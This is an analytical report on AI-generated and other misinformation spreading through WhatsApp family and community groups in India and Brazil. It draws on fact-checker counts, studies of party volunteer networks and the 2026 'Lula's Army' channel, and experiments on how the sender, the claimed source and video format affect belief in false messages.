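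DFRLab searched for the Portuguese words for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence", so it could find a fake only after somebody had called it one, and would miss any that everyone believed. The search also brought in things that were not deepfakes. In the city of Gravataí, for example, one judge accepted that a picture of two candidates as clowns was a deepfake, but another judge later ruled it a crude montage. DFRLab could not obtain the original material to analyze in about a fifth of the 78 cases.

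According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa identified 39 AI fakes in 2024, or 4.6 percent of its checks, and 159 in 2025, or 25 percent. The number of fakes roughly quadrupled, and the percentage rose even more because Lupa did fewer checks. The figures imply about 850 checks in 2024 and 640 in 2025. Scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements of fraudulent websites, dominated in 2024, while almost 45 percent of the AI content in 2025 had an ideological slant.

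In the same period, WhatsApp's part in spreading the misinformation that Lupa tracked fell from almost 90 percent to 46 percent. Lupa attributes the fall to false content spreading across more platforms, not to there being less of it on WhatsApp.

AI-made content accounts for a quarter of Lupa's checks, but its share of what Brazilians receive could be much smaller. Suppose a million private messages include 10,000 false ones, of which 500 are AI-made. Fact-checkers examine 1 percent of the ordinary falsehoods but 6 percent of the AI-made ones, because deepfakes are novel and alarming. They would then check 95 ordinary falsehoods and 30 AI fakes. AI fakes would make up 24 percent of the checks, but only 5 percent of the falsehoods and 0.05 percent of the messages. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that Lupa's figure and the Indian ones could describe similar groups.

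Lupa also tracked AI-made posts during the 2026 general election. It listed 554 deepfakes between August 16 and September 28, according to Bezerra's *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (2026). *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (Meio News, 2026) reports that these were among 920 AI-made posts, 371 of which were labeled as AI-made. *Mesmo proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (Portal iG, 2026) found that much of the material came from ordinary users rather than campaigns.

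By the eve of the October 25 runoff, the total had reached 1,423 posts, and 54 percent of them had no label, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The labeled share had therefore risen from 40 to 46 percent in under four weeks, so more than half of the newly listed posts had a label.

The tracker lists only AI-made posts, so its count of 1,423 can't be converted into a percentage without knowing how many election posts Brazilians published in total. Lupa also found these posts on social networks, not in private groups. Users may have forwarded some to thousands of family groups and others to none, and the forwarded copies may not have kept a label from the original post.

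### Old figures and new tools

The newest donated chats in these Indian studies are from September 2024, and the only hand count of AI-made items is a year older. The low Indian figures therefore predate today's video and voice tools. Making a convincing clip in an Indian language has since become much easier, so Garimella's suggestion that AI was not yet good at Hindi is no longer very reassuring.

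Lupa's figures also suggest an increase. A growing interest in deepfakes among fact-checkers could explain part of the rise from 4.6 to 25 percent, but probably not all of it. It is reasonable to assume that the AI-made share of viral messages in Indian groups is now above 1 percent. How far above is unknown, and a study from another country cannot establish it.

### Fakes that never go viral

Garimella's argument for sampling viral items works for a fake aimed at the whole country but not for one aimed at a single town or person. If someone clones a daughter's voice and sends the recording to her mother, nobody forwards it, so it never gets the label. A sample of only labeled messages will miss every such recording, however large it is.

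Many of the Brazilian fakes were local. DFRLab's 78 cases came from 67 cities, and outside São Paulo hardly any city had more than one. In Mirassol, a video in public WhatsApp groups used a fabricated recording of President Lula to invite the town's "leftists" to a party convention. It showed two local candidates as his party's allies, though they belonged to a different party. Such a video could matter a good deal in Mirassol but hardly anywhere else. It might reach most of the town's groups in three or four forwards, fewer than the five the label requires.

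AI also makes it easy to produce many versions of one message. A campaign could reach 50,000 people with a single video, or with 10,000 videos that each address a different family of five by name. A sample of viral items would probably include the single video and none of the 10,000, so a shift from mass to personalized fakes would look like a decline in fakes.

A random sample of ordinary messages avoids this problem but can easily miss rare items. Nemani and Garimella's annotators read 12,576 non-viral messages, about one in every 430. If the 5.5 million messages had included 100 non-viral AI fakes, the annotators would most likely have read none of them. They also had no category for AI-made content, so they would not have recorded a fake as AI-made even if they had read one.

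A few thousand messages would be enough for a usable estimate of how much content in the typical family chat is made with AI. If annotators who could reliably recognize such content read 3,000 randomly chosen messages and found none, they could be about 95 percent confident that the share was below 0.1 percent. Reliable recognition is harder to achieve than random sampling, because AI-made content becomes more difficult to recognize with each improvement in the tools.

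## How does campaign material reach family and community groups in India and Brazil?

A political party's material reaches a family's WhatsApp group only if a relative shares it, so parties target people and groups connected to the family. In India, the ruling party has spent a decade building local groups, many run by the members' neighbors. In Brazil, bulk messaging caused a scandal in 2018, and during the 2026 election a congressman asked millions of followers of a public WhatsApp channel to forward campaign material themselves.

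### From party headquarters to the polling booth

The best-documented network belongs to the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that has governed India since 2014. For *Inside the BJP's WhatsApp Machine* (2024), the news site Rest of World worked with Princeton University's Digital Witness Lab to trace the network through Mandi. Over five months, reporters joined local groups and interviewed party workers, volunteers and voters.

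Every day, the BJP's offices in New Delhi send out messages for regional and local groups. Chetan Singh Bragta, who runs the party's social media in Himachal Pradesh, the state that includes Mandi, reads them each morning to learn what the party wants people to talk about. He also holds a half-hour call with workers across the state, who tell him what is happening locally. Below the state groups are district and sub-district groups, and below those are groups for single "booths", the voters at one polling station. Himachal Pradesh has around 8,000 groups, at least one per booth. The party began building them in 2014 and had the structure in place for the 2017 state election.

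In the town of Mandi, a BJP worker said he had 500 volunteers running about 400 groups and expected to have 600 by polling day. The town has 26,000 residents, so 400 groups is one for every 65 people, though the groups overlap heavily. One party member on the local council belonged to at least 40. There are groups for farmers, doctors, traders, former soldiers, young people and women, and for the official caste and tribe categories.

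Residents do not always choose to join these groups. A local BJP leader showed the reporters a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers volunteers had collected. He spends three or four hours a day adding people from it to suitable groups by hand, and the reporters saw him add more than a hundred numbers to a group at once. He uses three accounts to avoid WhatsApp's spam detection, and he has gathered hundreds of groups into five WhatsApp Communities.

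According to Rest of World, unnamed party leaders told the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, that the BJP runs at least 5 million groups nationwide and can get a message from Delhi to anywhere in India within 12 minutes. India has about a million polling stations, so that would be about five groups per station. This is plausible if other towns resemble Mandi, but the leaders had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

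### Groups that do not look political

Some of the party's groups show no link to the party. One in Mandi is for keeping the town clean, and another is for residents who need help with odd jobs. Party workers call these "third-party" groups, and Digital Witness Lab calls them surrogate groups. The local leader said they get the content that the party considers unsuitable for its official groups, including satire, disinformation and hate speech. He said the national third-party team emails him so much of it that he gets tired of deleting it.

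The lab compared three kinds of groups around January 22, 2024, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated a temple in Ayodhya on the site of a destroyed mosque. The ceremony in effect opened his re-election campaign. The counts below come from the methodology Pulitzer Center published.

| Kind of group | Number of groups | Daily messages, week before | Daily messages, January 21–23 | Increase |
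|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly BJP | 10 | 124 | 234 | 89 percent |
| Surrogate | 5 | 129 | 255 | 98 percent |
| Organic (not run by party workers) | 5 | 62 | 72 | 16 percent |

If the surge had come only from the town's excitement about the temple, the organic groups should have had a larger surge too. The lab and Rest of World read the difference as a sign of an organized campaign, which fits what party workers told the reporters. But members of a fan club for a BJP politician would probably have been more excited than average without prompting, and the comparison includes only five organic groups.

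The surrogate groups were also the busiest. In the week before the ceremony, each averaged about 26 messages a day, twice as many as the openly political groups. Among messages of all kinds that had been forwarded at least twice, 14 percent of those about the temple were hostile to Muslims, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The lab's labelers did not have time to investigate every doubtful claim, so they did not produce a reliable count of disinformation.

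Three days after the ceremony, an electrician named Kanav Sharma saw a Facebook video of police dragging young men away, with captions falsely claiming that the men had attacked a religious procession in Mumbai. He posted it in the odd-jobs group, and within ten minutes it had reached groups with more than 1,700 residents. The video showed police at a protest in Hyderabad in 2022. Sharma told Rest of World that he had believed the caption.

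An anonymous account in the fan club forwarded a photograph of Arvind Kejriwal, a Hindu opposition leader, wearing a skullcap at a Muslim prayer in 2016. The caption called him a CIA asset and a terrorist. When reporters phoned, the account's owner eventually admitted forwarding disinformation from other groups and knowing that most of it was untrue.

Both items are cheapfakes, and the Mandi study did not measure AI-made content. It also did not track content into family groups, which the lab treated as off-limits. Nobody recorded whether any of the 1,700 residents forwarded Sharma's video to relatives, though some may well have.

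### What party workers' groups mostly carry

A larger study suggests that BJP groups carry much besides propaganda, although Mandi might give a different impression. In *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?*, Chauchard and Garimella (2022) examined 533 groups that party workers ran in Uttar Pradesh. Their team interviewed 2,937 local social media managers in the spring of 2019, more than two thirds of them from the BJP. The team later asked a random 1,547 of these managers to add the researchers to the main group each maintained, and about a third did so in a way that gave usable data.

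Human coders then classified around 40,000 images posted over nine months. Misinformation and hateful content together made up only a few percent of the images, in BJP groups as well as others. Most images were not clearly partisan. Many were greetings and good wishes, often with pictures of gods, and a large share was entertainment or small talk.

The party also seemed to have less control over the groups than it appears to have from Bragta's office. Chauchard and Garimella compared the groups' content with posts by party officials on the NaMo app, Modi's official app, and found that only 19 percent of the app's content ever appeared in the groups, where it was far from the most shared material. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the app is only one of the ways the party distributes material (the third-party material in Mandi came by email) and because the groups had five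 more years to develop before Rest of World studied them.

The managers who refused access may have had more to hide. Chauchard and Garimella doubt that this distorts the results much, because the managers who agreed resembled the others in party and in the work they did. They also note that most of the images were posted by ordinary members, who did not know that researchers were present. The study predates generative AI and excludes text, so it describes the groups that AI-made material would now enter but doesn't measure how much of it they contain.

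Chauchard and Garimella suggest that polarizing posts may have more effect because they are rare, or because they arrive alongside other content. A resident who would mute a group posting forty attack ads a day may keep reading one that posts a single attack among thirty-nine blessings, jokes and water-supply notices. The study did not test this, and a reader could easily miss one attack among forty posts.

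### The neighbor who works for a party

People who receive a campaign advertisement know that it comes from a campaign and can allow for bias. When a neighbour sends the same material, it looks like his own opinion. A woman may trust the man who runs her local odd-jobs group because he found her a plumber last month, without knowing that he is also a BJP volunteer.

In the earlier worked example, a forward from a careful cousin rightly raised a woman's belief in a clip from 0.3 to about 0.68. A forward from a volunteer who sends everything that helps his party, true or not, should leave her belief at 0.3, but if she treats him as a careful neighbor, it will rise to about 0.68 anyway. This can happen even if he believes every clip he sends, because he may not see checking them as his job.

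The volunteers' neighborliness is sometimes genuine. Bragta says that nobody in his state's operation is paid, and volunteers use their own phones and laptops. The Mandi leader added that the party often repays them with jobs, government resources or contracts. Many of them hold sincere political views and would talk politics with their neighbors whether or not they received material from Delhi. It is therefore hard to say when a conversation becomes a campaign, and a rule requiring "political accounts" to identify themselves would be hard to apply to a volunteer who posts both party cartoons and lost-dog notices.

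Still, many members of these groups barely know the administrator. Chauchard and Garimella report that party workers are under pressure to add as many numbers as they can, often through very weak ties. Such a group looks like a community chat, but its members may not have the same trust in it. The BJP has also used the language of kinship. In March 2024 it launched a campaign called "Modi's family" and asked members of an internal state group to add the phrase to their profiles.

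### Brazil: from bulk messages to ten million followers

Brazil's first WhatsApp scandal involved bulk messages from strangers. In October 2018, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that companies were paying for such messages against the Workers' Party, the main rival of Jair Bolsonaro, who won the presidency that month. A year later, WhatsApp acknowledged that companies had broken its rules by using bulk messaging during the campaign. Brazil's electoral court banned the practice in December 2019. In 2021, the court declined to remove Bolsonaro from office over the 2018 messages because it lacked proof of how serious they had been.

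The system included activists as well as bulk senders. Chauchard and Garimella cite reports of a structured network of pro-Bolsonaro activists on WhatsApp, who attacked the political system and the mainstream press as corrupt. They also cite surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which more than one in six WhatsApp users in India and Brazil reportedly used groups that partisans had organized. WhatsApp agreed to keep Communities out of Brazil until after the 2022 election, so campaigners there did not have the tool that the Mandi leader later used to combine his groups.

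The left ran the largest documented operation of 2026. Ribeiro (2026) reports in *Lula's late bet on a social media general ahead of the runoff* that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party finished the first round on October 4 1.87 percentage points behind Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair Bolsonaro's son. André Janones, a congressman allied with Lula, then used a WhatsApp channel called "Lula's Army" to organize supporters for the runoff. Like all WhatsApp channels, it was public and outside the closed network.

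Janones's WhatsApp channel for Lula grew from 60,000 users to almost 11 million in three weeks, according to La Nación's *Como se organizó el ‘ejército digital’ de Lula*. Areias (2026), in *Canal de Janones para Lula ultrapassa 1 milhão no WhatsApp*, reports that it had passed one million by October 6, when Janones was already asking followers to recruit others. Brasil de Fato's *Engajamento do ‘Exército do Lula’ foi 76 vezes mais rápido* (2026) found that the channel drew engagement 76 times faster than "Flávio's Troop", its rival on WhatsApp.

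For *Inside Lula's Army*, Afonso (2026) used the AI model Claude to go through 1,151 text messages and 104 voice notes from the channel. Janones issued numbered "missions", in which he often told followers to like a post, comment with a set phrase, share it, send it to every Instagram contact and forward it to every WhatsApp group, in that order. By the channel's own count, 3 to 4 million people heard each voice note. If one listener in a hundred forwarded something to a single group, 30,000 to 40,000 groups would receive it from somebody they knew. The one-in-a-hundred rate is illustrative, since nobody has published a count of forwards from the channel into private groups.

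Much of the effort went into open platforms. Janones wanted his followers to act at the same moment so that a topic would trend on X, and he had them flood the hashtag #NortheasternersWithLula to push down an opposing one that shared the word "Northeasterners". He also told them never to engage with the other side's posts, even to rebut them, because any interaction would help those posts spread. WhatsApp was thus used to direct people's activity on open platforms, as well as to share what they found there. Content also continued to move from other networks to WhatsApp. In July, a report by Lupa described WhatsApp as helping rumors from those networks go viral (Caniato, 2026, *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão*).

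The channel does not seem to have depended on fabrication. On October 12, electoral court staff found no fake news in it but warned of coordinated mass messaging (The Rio Times, *Brazil Court Staff Find No Fake News in 3M Lula Channel*, 2026). The court's president later ruled out a 48-hour ban before the vote on channels with more than 200,000 followers (Brasil de Fato, *Nunes Marques descarta votar veto a canais políticos de WhatsApp*, 2026). In a separate complaint resembling the one from 2018, Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign asked the court to cancel Lula's candidacy, alleging that WhatsApp messages had been sent with the help of official data (Morales, *Bolsonaro Camp Asks Court to Bar Lula*, 2026).

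Lula won the runoff on October 25. It was the first time the first-round leader had lost since Brazil adopted two-round presidential elections. In *A decisão de Janones no canal ‘Exército do Lula’* (Shores, 2026), a co-founder of the data company Palver says Janones's digital strategy was decisive. BBC News Mundo's *El “ejército digital” de 10 millones de personas en WhatsApp* (2026) also says the channel helped turn online enthusiasm into votes, but Afonso writes that nobody knows whether it was a significant factor.

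Alarm at Flávio Bolsonaro's unexpectedly strong first round is a good alternative explanation for Lula's later gain of more than ten million votes. IPG Journal's *Zurückgeschlagen* (2026) notes that the campaign had been almost uneventful until that result changed its mood. The same alarm could have brought people both to the polls and to the channel, which would make the channel's growth partly a symptom of Lula's recovery. There is no evidence linking the channel's ten million followers to the people who cast the extra votes.

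### Invented people and an absent father

The best-known AI-made items of the 2026 campaign appeared at a party event or on open platforms. None of the following four was reported to have circulated in private groups.

- **Jair Bolsonaro's avatar.** In July, the Liberal Party's convention in São Paulo featured an AI-generated version of the former president, who was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. It appeared to urge the audience to welcome his son as a candidate. The electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro, on the ground that this was a private event before his candidacy was official, according to AP (2026). Its documented audience was the convention.
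- **The dancing supporter.** A young woman dances beside Flávio Bolsonaro at rallies in several videos, but she does not exist. The videos drew millions of views online, as Panamerican Dispatch (2026), in *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections*, reports.
- **"Dona Maria".** A Bolsonaro supporter, Daniel Cristiano, created this elderly Black woman who complains about the Workers' Party. By April, one Instagram account in her name had 730,000 followers. She also appeared on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok and Instagram removed her, and Cristiano opened new accounts.
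- **The street cleaner.** On October 13, Eduarda Campopiano, a newly elected state legislator, posted on X an AI-generated image of a Black woman cleaning a São Paulo street after a Workers' Party protest. The graffiti was real but the woman was not. The post had no AI label and drew 2 million views.

The avatar is a deepfake, but it may have deceived few people in the hall because the audience knew where he was. The three women do not imitate real people, so they are not deepfakes in the usual sense. The electoral court adopted a broader definition for political advertising in a separate 5–2 vote. That definition covers realistic AI content showing any "living, deceased or fictional person".

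Any of these could have entered family groups later. Dona Maria was described as AI-generated on her TikTok account, but a saved video would arrive without that description, and she would sound like another aunt in the group, a plausible older woman with strong opinions. Rafaela Ferreira, a researcher at Brazil's Institute for Research on Internet and Society, told Panamerican Dispatch that the character's age lends her credibility because people tend to see older people as wise.

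Fake endorsements were the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). They show an apparently ordinary person vouching for a candidate, a role that BJP volunteers fill in person. But Dona Maria, an invented woman on TikTok, has no history of helping her viewers with everyday problems such as finding a plumber. DW's *Por que Whatsapp virou arma poderosa na campanha eleitoral* (2026) argues that WhatsApp campaigning is effective because a message from an acquaintance carries more weight than official propaganda. Dona Maria's videos can carry that weight only when a real acquaintance forwards them.

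### The two countries compared

| | India (BJP, 2024) | Brazil (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who distributes | Volunteers in a standing hierarchy | Supporters recruited during the campaign, and individual creators |
| Where | Groups for booths, castes, trades and neighborhoods | A public channel and open platforms, then the supporters' own groups |
| How material would enter a family group | A member of a local group forwards it | A follower or viewer forwards it |
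| What AI makes cheaper | Versions for each language, caste or trade | Invented supporters and endorsements |

The last entry for India is an inference, because the studies of party groups predate most current AI tools and the state elections of 2025 and 2026, during which both main parties used AI openly. In September 2025, the BJP's branch in Assam posted an AI-made video on X that imagined Muslims taking over the state if the party lost power. The same month, the Bihar branch of Congress, the main opposition party, posted one in which Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. X is an open platform, so these posts are not evidence of what reached the polling-booth groups.

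They do show that Congress can make AI videos as easily as the BJP can. But Congress lacks people to pass them on in a place like Mandi.

### Is distribution the scarce resource?

Shivam Shankar Singh, a political consultant who once worked with the BJP, told Rest of World that "distribution matters more than narrative". Garimella similarly argued that the BJP is so well coordinated that the opposition has no comparable infrastructure. In his data from a village in the state of Jharkhand, less than 1 percent of the content supported Congress or criticized the BJP. If Singh and Garimella are right, generative AI should change Indian campaigns less than many people expect, because it makes content cheaper to produce and content was never in short supply.

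The Mandi leader's inbox is good evidence for this, since he receives more material than he can use. The 500 unread messages on a colleague's phone suggest that readers also get more than they can read. Sharma's video took no work to make because somebody else had filmed it two years earlier, but the party spent a decade building the groups that carried it. Those groups are also hard to maintain. The leader said that 30 to 40 percent of booth-level volunteers leave and need replacing, because the party cannot reward everyone. The Jharkhand figure is weaker evidence, since a village that simply preferred the BJP would produce much the same result.

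Dona Maria is the best counterexample. One man with no party hierarchy built her an audience of hundreds of thousands, because Instagram and TikTok show people posts from accounts they have never heard of. Lula's Army also suggests that a campaign can build distribution in weeks when enough people are afraid of losing, though Janones was a well-known politician working for a sitting president. A small or foreign group with an AI tool could imitate Dona Maria more easily than Lula's Army.

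How much this helps inside closed networks depends on how well a message spreads after it arrives. In the earlier model, R was the average number of new groups a message reaches from each group it enters. If R is below 1, a message reaches an average of 1 / (1 − R) groups for each group it starts in, including that group. Suppose a party can start a message in 8,000 groups and a lone creator can start one in just 20 groups.

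| R | Groups reached by the party | Groups reached by the creator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 40,000 | 100 |

These figures are illustrative and ignore overlap between groups. If AI helps both the party and the creator make more engaging content, and R rises from 0.6 to 0.8, both double their reach, but the party still reaches 400 times as many groups. AI then widens the absolute gap in favor of whoever already has the network. If R rises above 1, a message can keep spreading from almost any starting point, so the creator's 20 groups may be enough to reach a wide audience.

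Most messages seem to be on the party's side of that line, since only about 1 percent of the donated messages from Uttar Pradesh had the forwarded-many-times label. A fabrication that crosses the line could come from anyone. Open platforms also let the creator start in more groups. If one in a thousand of Dona Maria's 730,000 Instagram followers sent a video to a single group, she would start with 730 groups instead of 20, still less than a tenth of the party's total.

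Some deceptions, such as the false recording of Lula in the small Brazilian city of Mirassol, only have to reach one town, and a local campaigner who belongs to a dozen of its groups can manage that alone. Before AI, making a convincing recording of the president might have cost more than such a campaign was worth. Garimella's argument holds for anyone who wants to reach a country's families through their neighbors, because distribution is the scarcer resource there. It is weaker for a fake aimed at one town.

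## Do people believe a false message more when someone close sends it?

Parties work hard to have their material arrive from a neighbor or relative because they assume people will then believe it more. Experiments only partly support this assumption. People believe a story more when someone they trust shares it than when someone they distrust does. But experiments on close friends and relatives have had conflicting results, and none of them used AI-made content.

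A forwarded message also gives the recipient several cues: who forwarded it, what source it claims, and how it looks and sounds. Suppose an aunt forwards her niece a video in which a BBC newsreader announces that a bank has failed. AI can forge the newsreader and make the picture more convincing, but the video still comes from the aunt unless someone is impersonating her.

### Who forwarded it

The Media Insight Project, run jointly by the American Press Institute and the AP-NORC polling center, conducted the best-known experiment on sharers in late 2016. It showed 1,489 American adults a mock Facebook post with a genuine article about diabetes (Sterrett, Malato and colleagues, 2018, *Who Shared It?*). Participants had already rated eight public figures, including Oprah Winfrey and the television doctor Mehmet Oz. Half saw the post shared by a figure they trusted and half by one they distrusted.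 The researchers also varied the article's publisher, which was either the Associated Press or an invented site, DailyNewsReview.com.

CBS News reported that 50 percent of participants said the article got the facts right when they trusted the person who shared it, compared with 35 percent when they distrusted the sharer. A trusted sharer raised trust in the article by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). The Associated Press's name added at most 0.1 points.

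Sterrett and colleagues suggest that the effect could be even stronger when people know the sharer personally. But the experiment had no neutral sharer, so distrust may account for much of the gap. Someone who dislikes Dr. Oz may doubt anything he posts. People's trust in a cousin and an acquaintance would also rarely differ as much as their trust in a celebrity they trust and one they distrust. The article was also true, so the experiment did not test deception.

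In *Twitter and Endorsed Fake News* (2022), 267 Twitter users rated false news about COVID-19 as more credible when a close contact had retweeted it than when a celebrity had. This is some evidence that people believe a false message more when someone close sends it, though a celebrity is a poor stand-in for the acquaintances in a large WhatsApp group.

Osatuyi and Dennis (2024), in *The strength of weak ties and fake news believability*, made the more useful comparison and seemed to find the opposite. They asked 250 people to name real people they were close to (strong ties) and acquaintances (weak ties), then showed them Facebook posts that one of those people had supposedly shared. Two of the four headlines were false, and participants found these more believable when they seemed to come from weak ties. Nieman Lab's *You're more likely to believe fake news shared by someone you barely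 know* (2024) presents this as people believing acquaintances over their best friends.

However, the result holds only after controlling for how trustworthy participants thought the sharer was. They rated their close friends as more honest, more caring and better at providing reliable information, and higher ratings for reliability went with greater belief. Suppose, for illustration, that each point of rated reliability adds 0.5 to belief, and that people rate a close friend one point higher than an acquaintance. If acquaintances have an advantage of 0.3 when reliability ratings are equal, the false story is still 0.2 more believable from the friend. In a family group, a reader's opinion of her brother affects whether she believes him, so the comparison without the control is the relevant one.

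The experiment on forwarded messages that most resembles a family group took place in Argentina in December 2019. In *When it comes to scientific information, WhatsApp users in Argentina are not fools*, Wagner describes how 1,066 people read true or false news about vaccines and climate change and imagined that a relative, friend or colleague had sent it on WhatsApp. They found the news less credible than a control group did and were less willing to share it. Wagner reports that they were wary whatever the relationship, which suggests that a relative's name had no special effect.

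This looks like buffering, but the control group makes the comparison less clear. Its members read only the true stories and imagined finding them in a newspaper. They may have given higher ratings because they trusted newspapers, or because nothing they read was false. WhatsApp funded the research, although Wagner says the team designed it independently.

Taken together, these experiments don't show that closeness reliably raises or lowers belief. The earlier worked example showed that a forward should count for more only if the sender is selective, and people have both careful and careless relatives. The average effect of closeness could therefore be near zero even if each person gives great weight to forwards from careful relatives and none to forwards from careless ones.

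### What source it claims

In 2018 a video reporting nuclear war between Russia and NATO went viral on WhatsApp. It showed an actor in a studio that closely resembled the BBC's, with the BBC's logo and graphics. A company had made the video to test how clients would react to a disaster and had labeled the original as fiction, but the viral clips lacked that disclaimer. The BBC had to issue a clarification. The same clip spread again in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

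Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) tell this story in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* to introduce an experiment on how adding a news organisation's name to a message affects the people who read it. In May and June 2023 they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source. A short note above it read "Came across this just now. Worth thinking about." None of the text or images were AI-generated.

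Participants rated the message from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true").

| Claimed source | True message | False message | Discernment (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2.012 | 1.887 | 0.125 |
| None | 1.840 | 1.649 | 0.191 |

Across true and false messages, the BBC label raised belief by about 0.2 points, or a little under 0.2 standard deviations. This effect is small, but larger than that of a message being true, which added 0.16. The gap in belief between true and false messages was narrower with the label, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47). The label therefore increased belief in false messages without measurably changing how well people told true from false.

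People were poor at telling true messages from false ones to begin with, partly because the task was hard. Few people could say from memory whether the sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, as the false climate message predicted, or by 0.1 to 0.2°C, as the true one did.

Source labels are a practical danger because a forger can add the BBC's name to every false message, while people who copy and paste a true BBC report often leave the name out. Readers would then see false messages with the label (the table's top row) and true ones without it (the bottom row), which scored about the same (1.887 and 1.840).

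Sterrett and colleagues found that the publisher hardly mattered, which seems to conflict with this. But their participants always saw an outlet's name, and DailyNewsReview.com sounds plausible, whereas Vaccari and colleagues compared the BBC with no source at all. Naming any outlet may account for much of the effect. They cite a similar result from Colombia and Mexico, where a link to the outlet that had published a false story made the story more credible in mocked-up WhatsApp messages.

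How much a story's claimed source matters can also depend on who forwards the story. In *Free but fake speech* (2021), Di Domenico, Nunan and colleagues asked 277 people to name either their closest friend or a casual acquaintance, and to imagine that this person had shared a false Facebook story about shoes catching fire. Some saw the story's dubious source, "blog.thetruth.org", before the headline, and others saw the headline first. When an acquaintance had shared the story, putting the source first reduced trust in the story from 2.2 to 1.7. When the closest friend had shared it, the order made no significant difference.

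If this is right, closeness can amplify deception by making people overlook a warning sign, even when it doesn't directly increase belief. The evidence is shaky. The paper describes the equivalent interaction for willingness to share as marginally significant, but the reported F statistic of 12.56 and p-value of 0.06 cannot both be correct with a sample of this size.

### What it looks and sounds like

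S. Shyam Sundar, Maria Molina and Eugene Cho tested whether people in India believe a false story more as a video than as audio or text. *Video fake news believed more, shared more than text and audio versions* (Swayne, 2021) reports that they made video, audio and text versions of three stories from Indian fact-checking sites. They then showed 180 people from rural and urban areas one version as a WhatsApp message on a researcher's phone, and asked them to imagine seeing it in one of their groups.

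| Format | Believed it | Would share it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 58 percent | 78 percent |
| Audio | 48 percent | 63 percent |
| Text | 33 percent | 67 percent |

If about 60 people saw each format, video's 25-point advantage over text in belief has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 11-point advantage in sharing could easily be due to chance. Video was most persuasive among people with little involvement in the topic, while those who cared more about it tended to find text and audio more convincing. The stories were older hoaxes, not deepfakes.

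Interviews suggest one reason why people believe deceptive videos. For *It Matches My Worldview* (2022), Shahid, Kamath and colleagues sent four ten-second clips over WhatsApp to 36 social media users in India, 21 of them rural, and interviewed them afterwards. Three of the clips were deepfakes, including a lip-synced one of the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar. Most participants did not know that people could digitally alter a video. To them, a "fake video" was one with inaccurate information. The few who knew about doctored videos expected them to look low-quality.

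Someone with that understanding checks whether a claim sounds right, but has no reason to ask whether the minister in the video really said it. The interviews took place in the summer of 2021, and public awareness of AI has grown a great deal since. The sample was also only 36 people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common the belief was.

### Deepfakes against text and cheapfakes

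In experiments, deepfakes have shown a weaker and less consistent advantage than other video. In Ireland, Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. They showed 443 people a damaging invented story about the politician Simon Harris or Mary Lou McDonald, alongside true stories (Hedrih, 2025, *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*).

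Six percent of those who read the story as text later said they remembered the invented event. This rose to 14 percent for audio or video deepfakes, and to 25 percent for a better deepfake the student made with a paid service. Willingness to vote for Harris was 23 percent lower among people who saw the paid deepfake about him, and 31 percent lower among those who heard an audio-only fake. The stories about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format. The allegation and its target may therefore matter as much as how the fake was made.

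More than three quarters of participants could pick out the invented story when asked. But a third also marked a true story as fake, so some of them were probably just suspicious of everything.

In *Beyond Credibility* (2025), Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler compared a deepfake with simpler methods of deception. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One was authentic. The other three supported the false claim that she mainly welcomed Christian refugees, using a misleading caption, audio spliced in from other interviews, or an AI-altered video in which she seems to say it. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

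| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Von der Leyen's integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper's text gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals imply 2.73, so this looks like a typing error.)

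People who saw the deepfake believed the false claim more than those who saw the authentic video, by 0.30 standard deviations, even though the deepfake was the least credible version. The cheapfake raised belief by 0.44, which was not significantly different from the deepfake's effect. Weikmann and colleagues tested four false beliefs and found an effect only on this one, which the video was most directly about. Only the deepfake significantly damaged von der Leyen's reputation, also by 0.30.

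Spotting a fake may not be enough to prevent harm to the politician it depicts. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an earlier experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, which found that deepfakes hurt reputations even among viewers who recognized them as fake.

The cheapfake and the deepfake differed in voice as well as technique. The cheapfake used von der Leyen's real voice, while the deepfake used a human impersonator's voice and an app that changed only her lips. Viewers may have rejected the deepfake because of the voice rather than the picture.

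Visible flaws probably explain much of the deepfake's low credibility. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 333, 355 and 365 Americans, using a lesson about viruses. Blurring the picture with a ghostly double made the lesson less credible, and so did giving the presenter a deepfaked face or voice, though people learned about as much either way. The deepfakes dated from 2023, and the researchers made the face with a tool that produced an image only 256 pixels wide.

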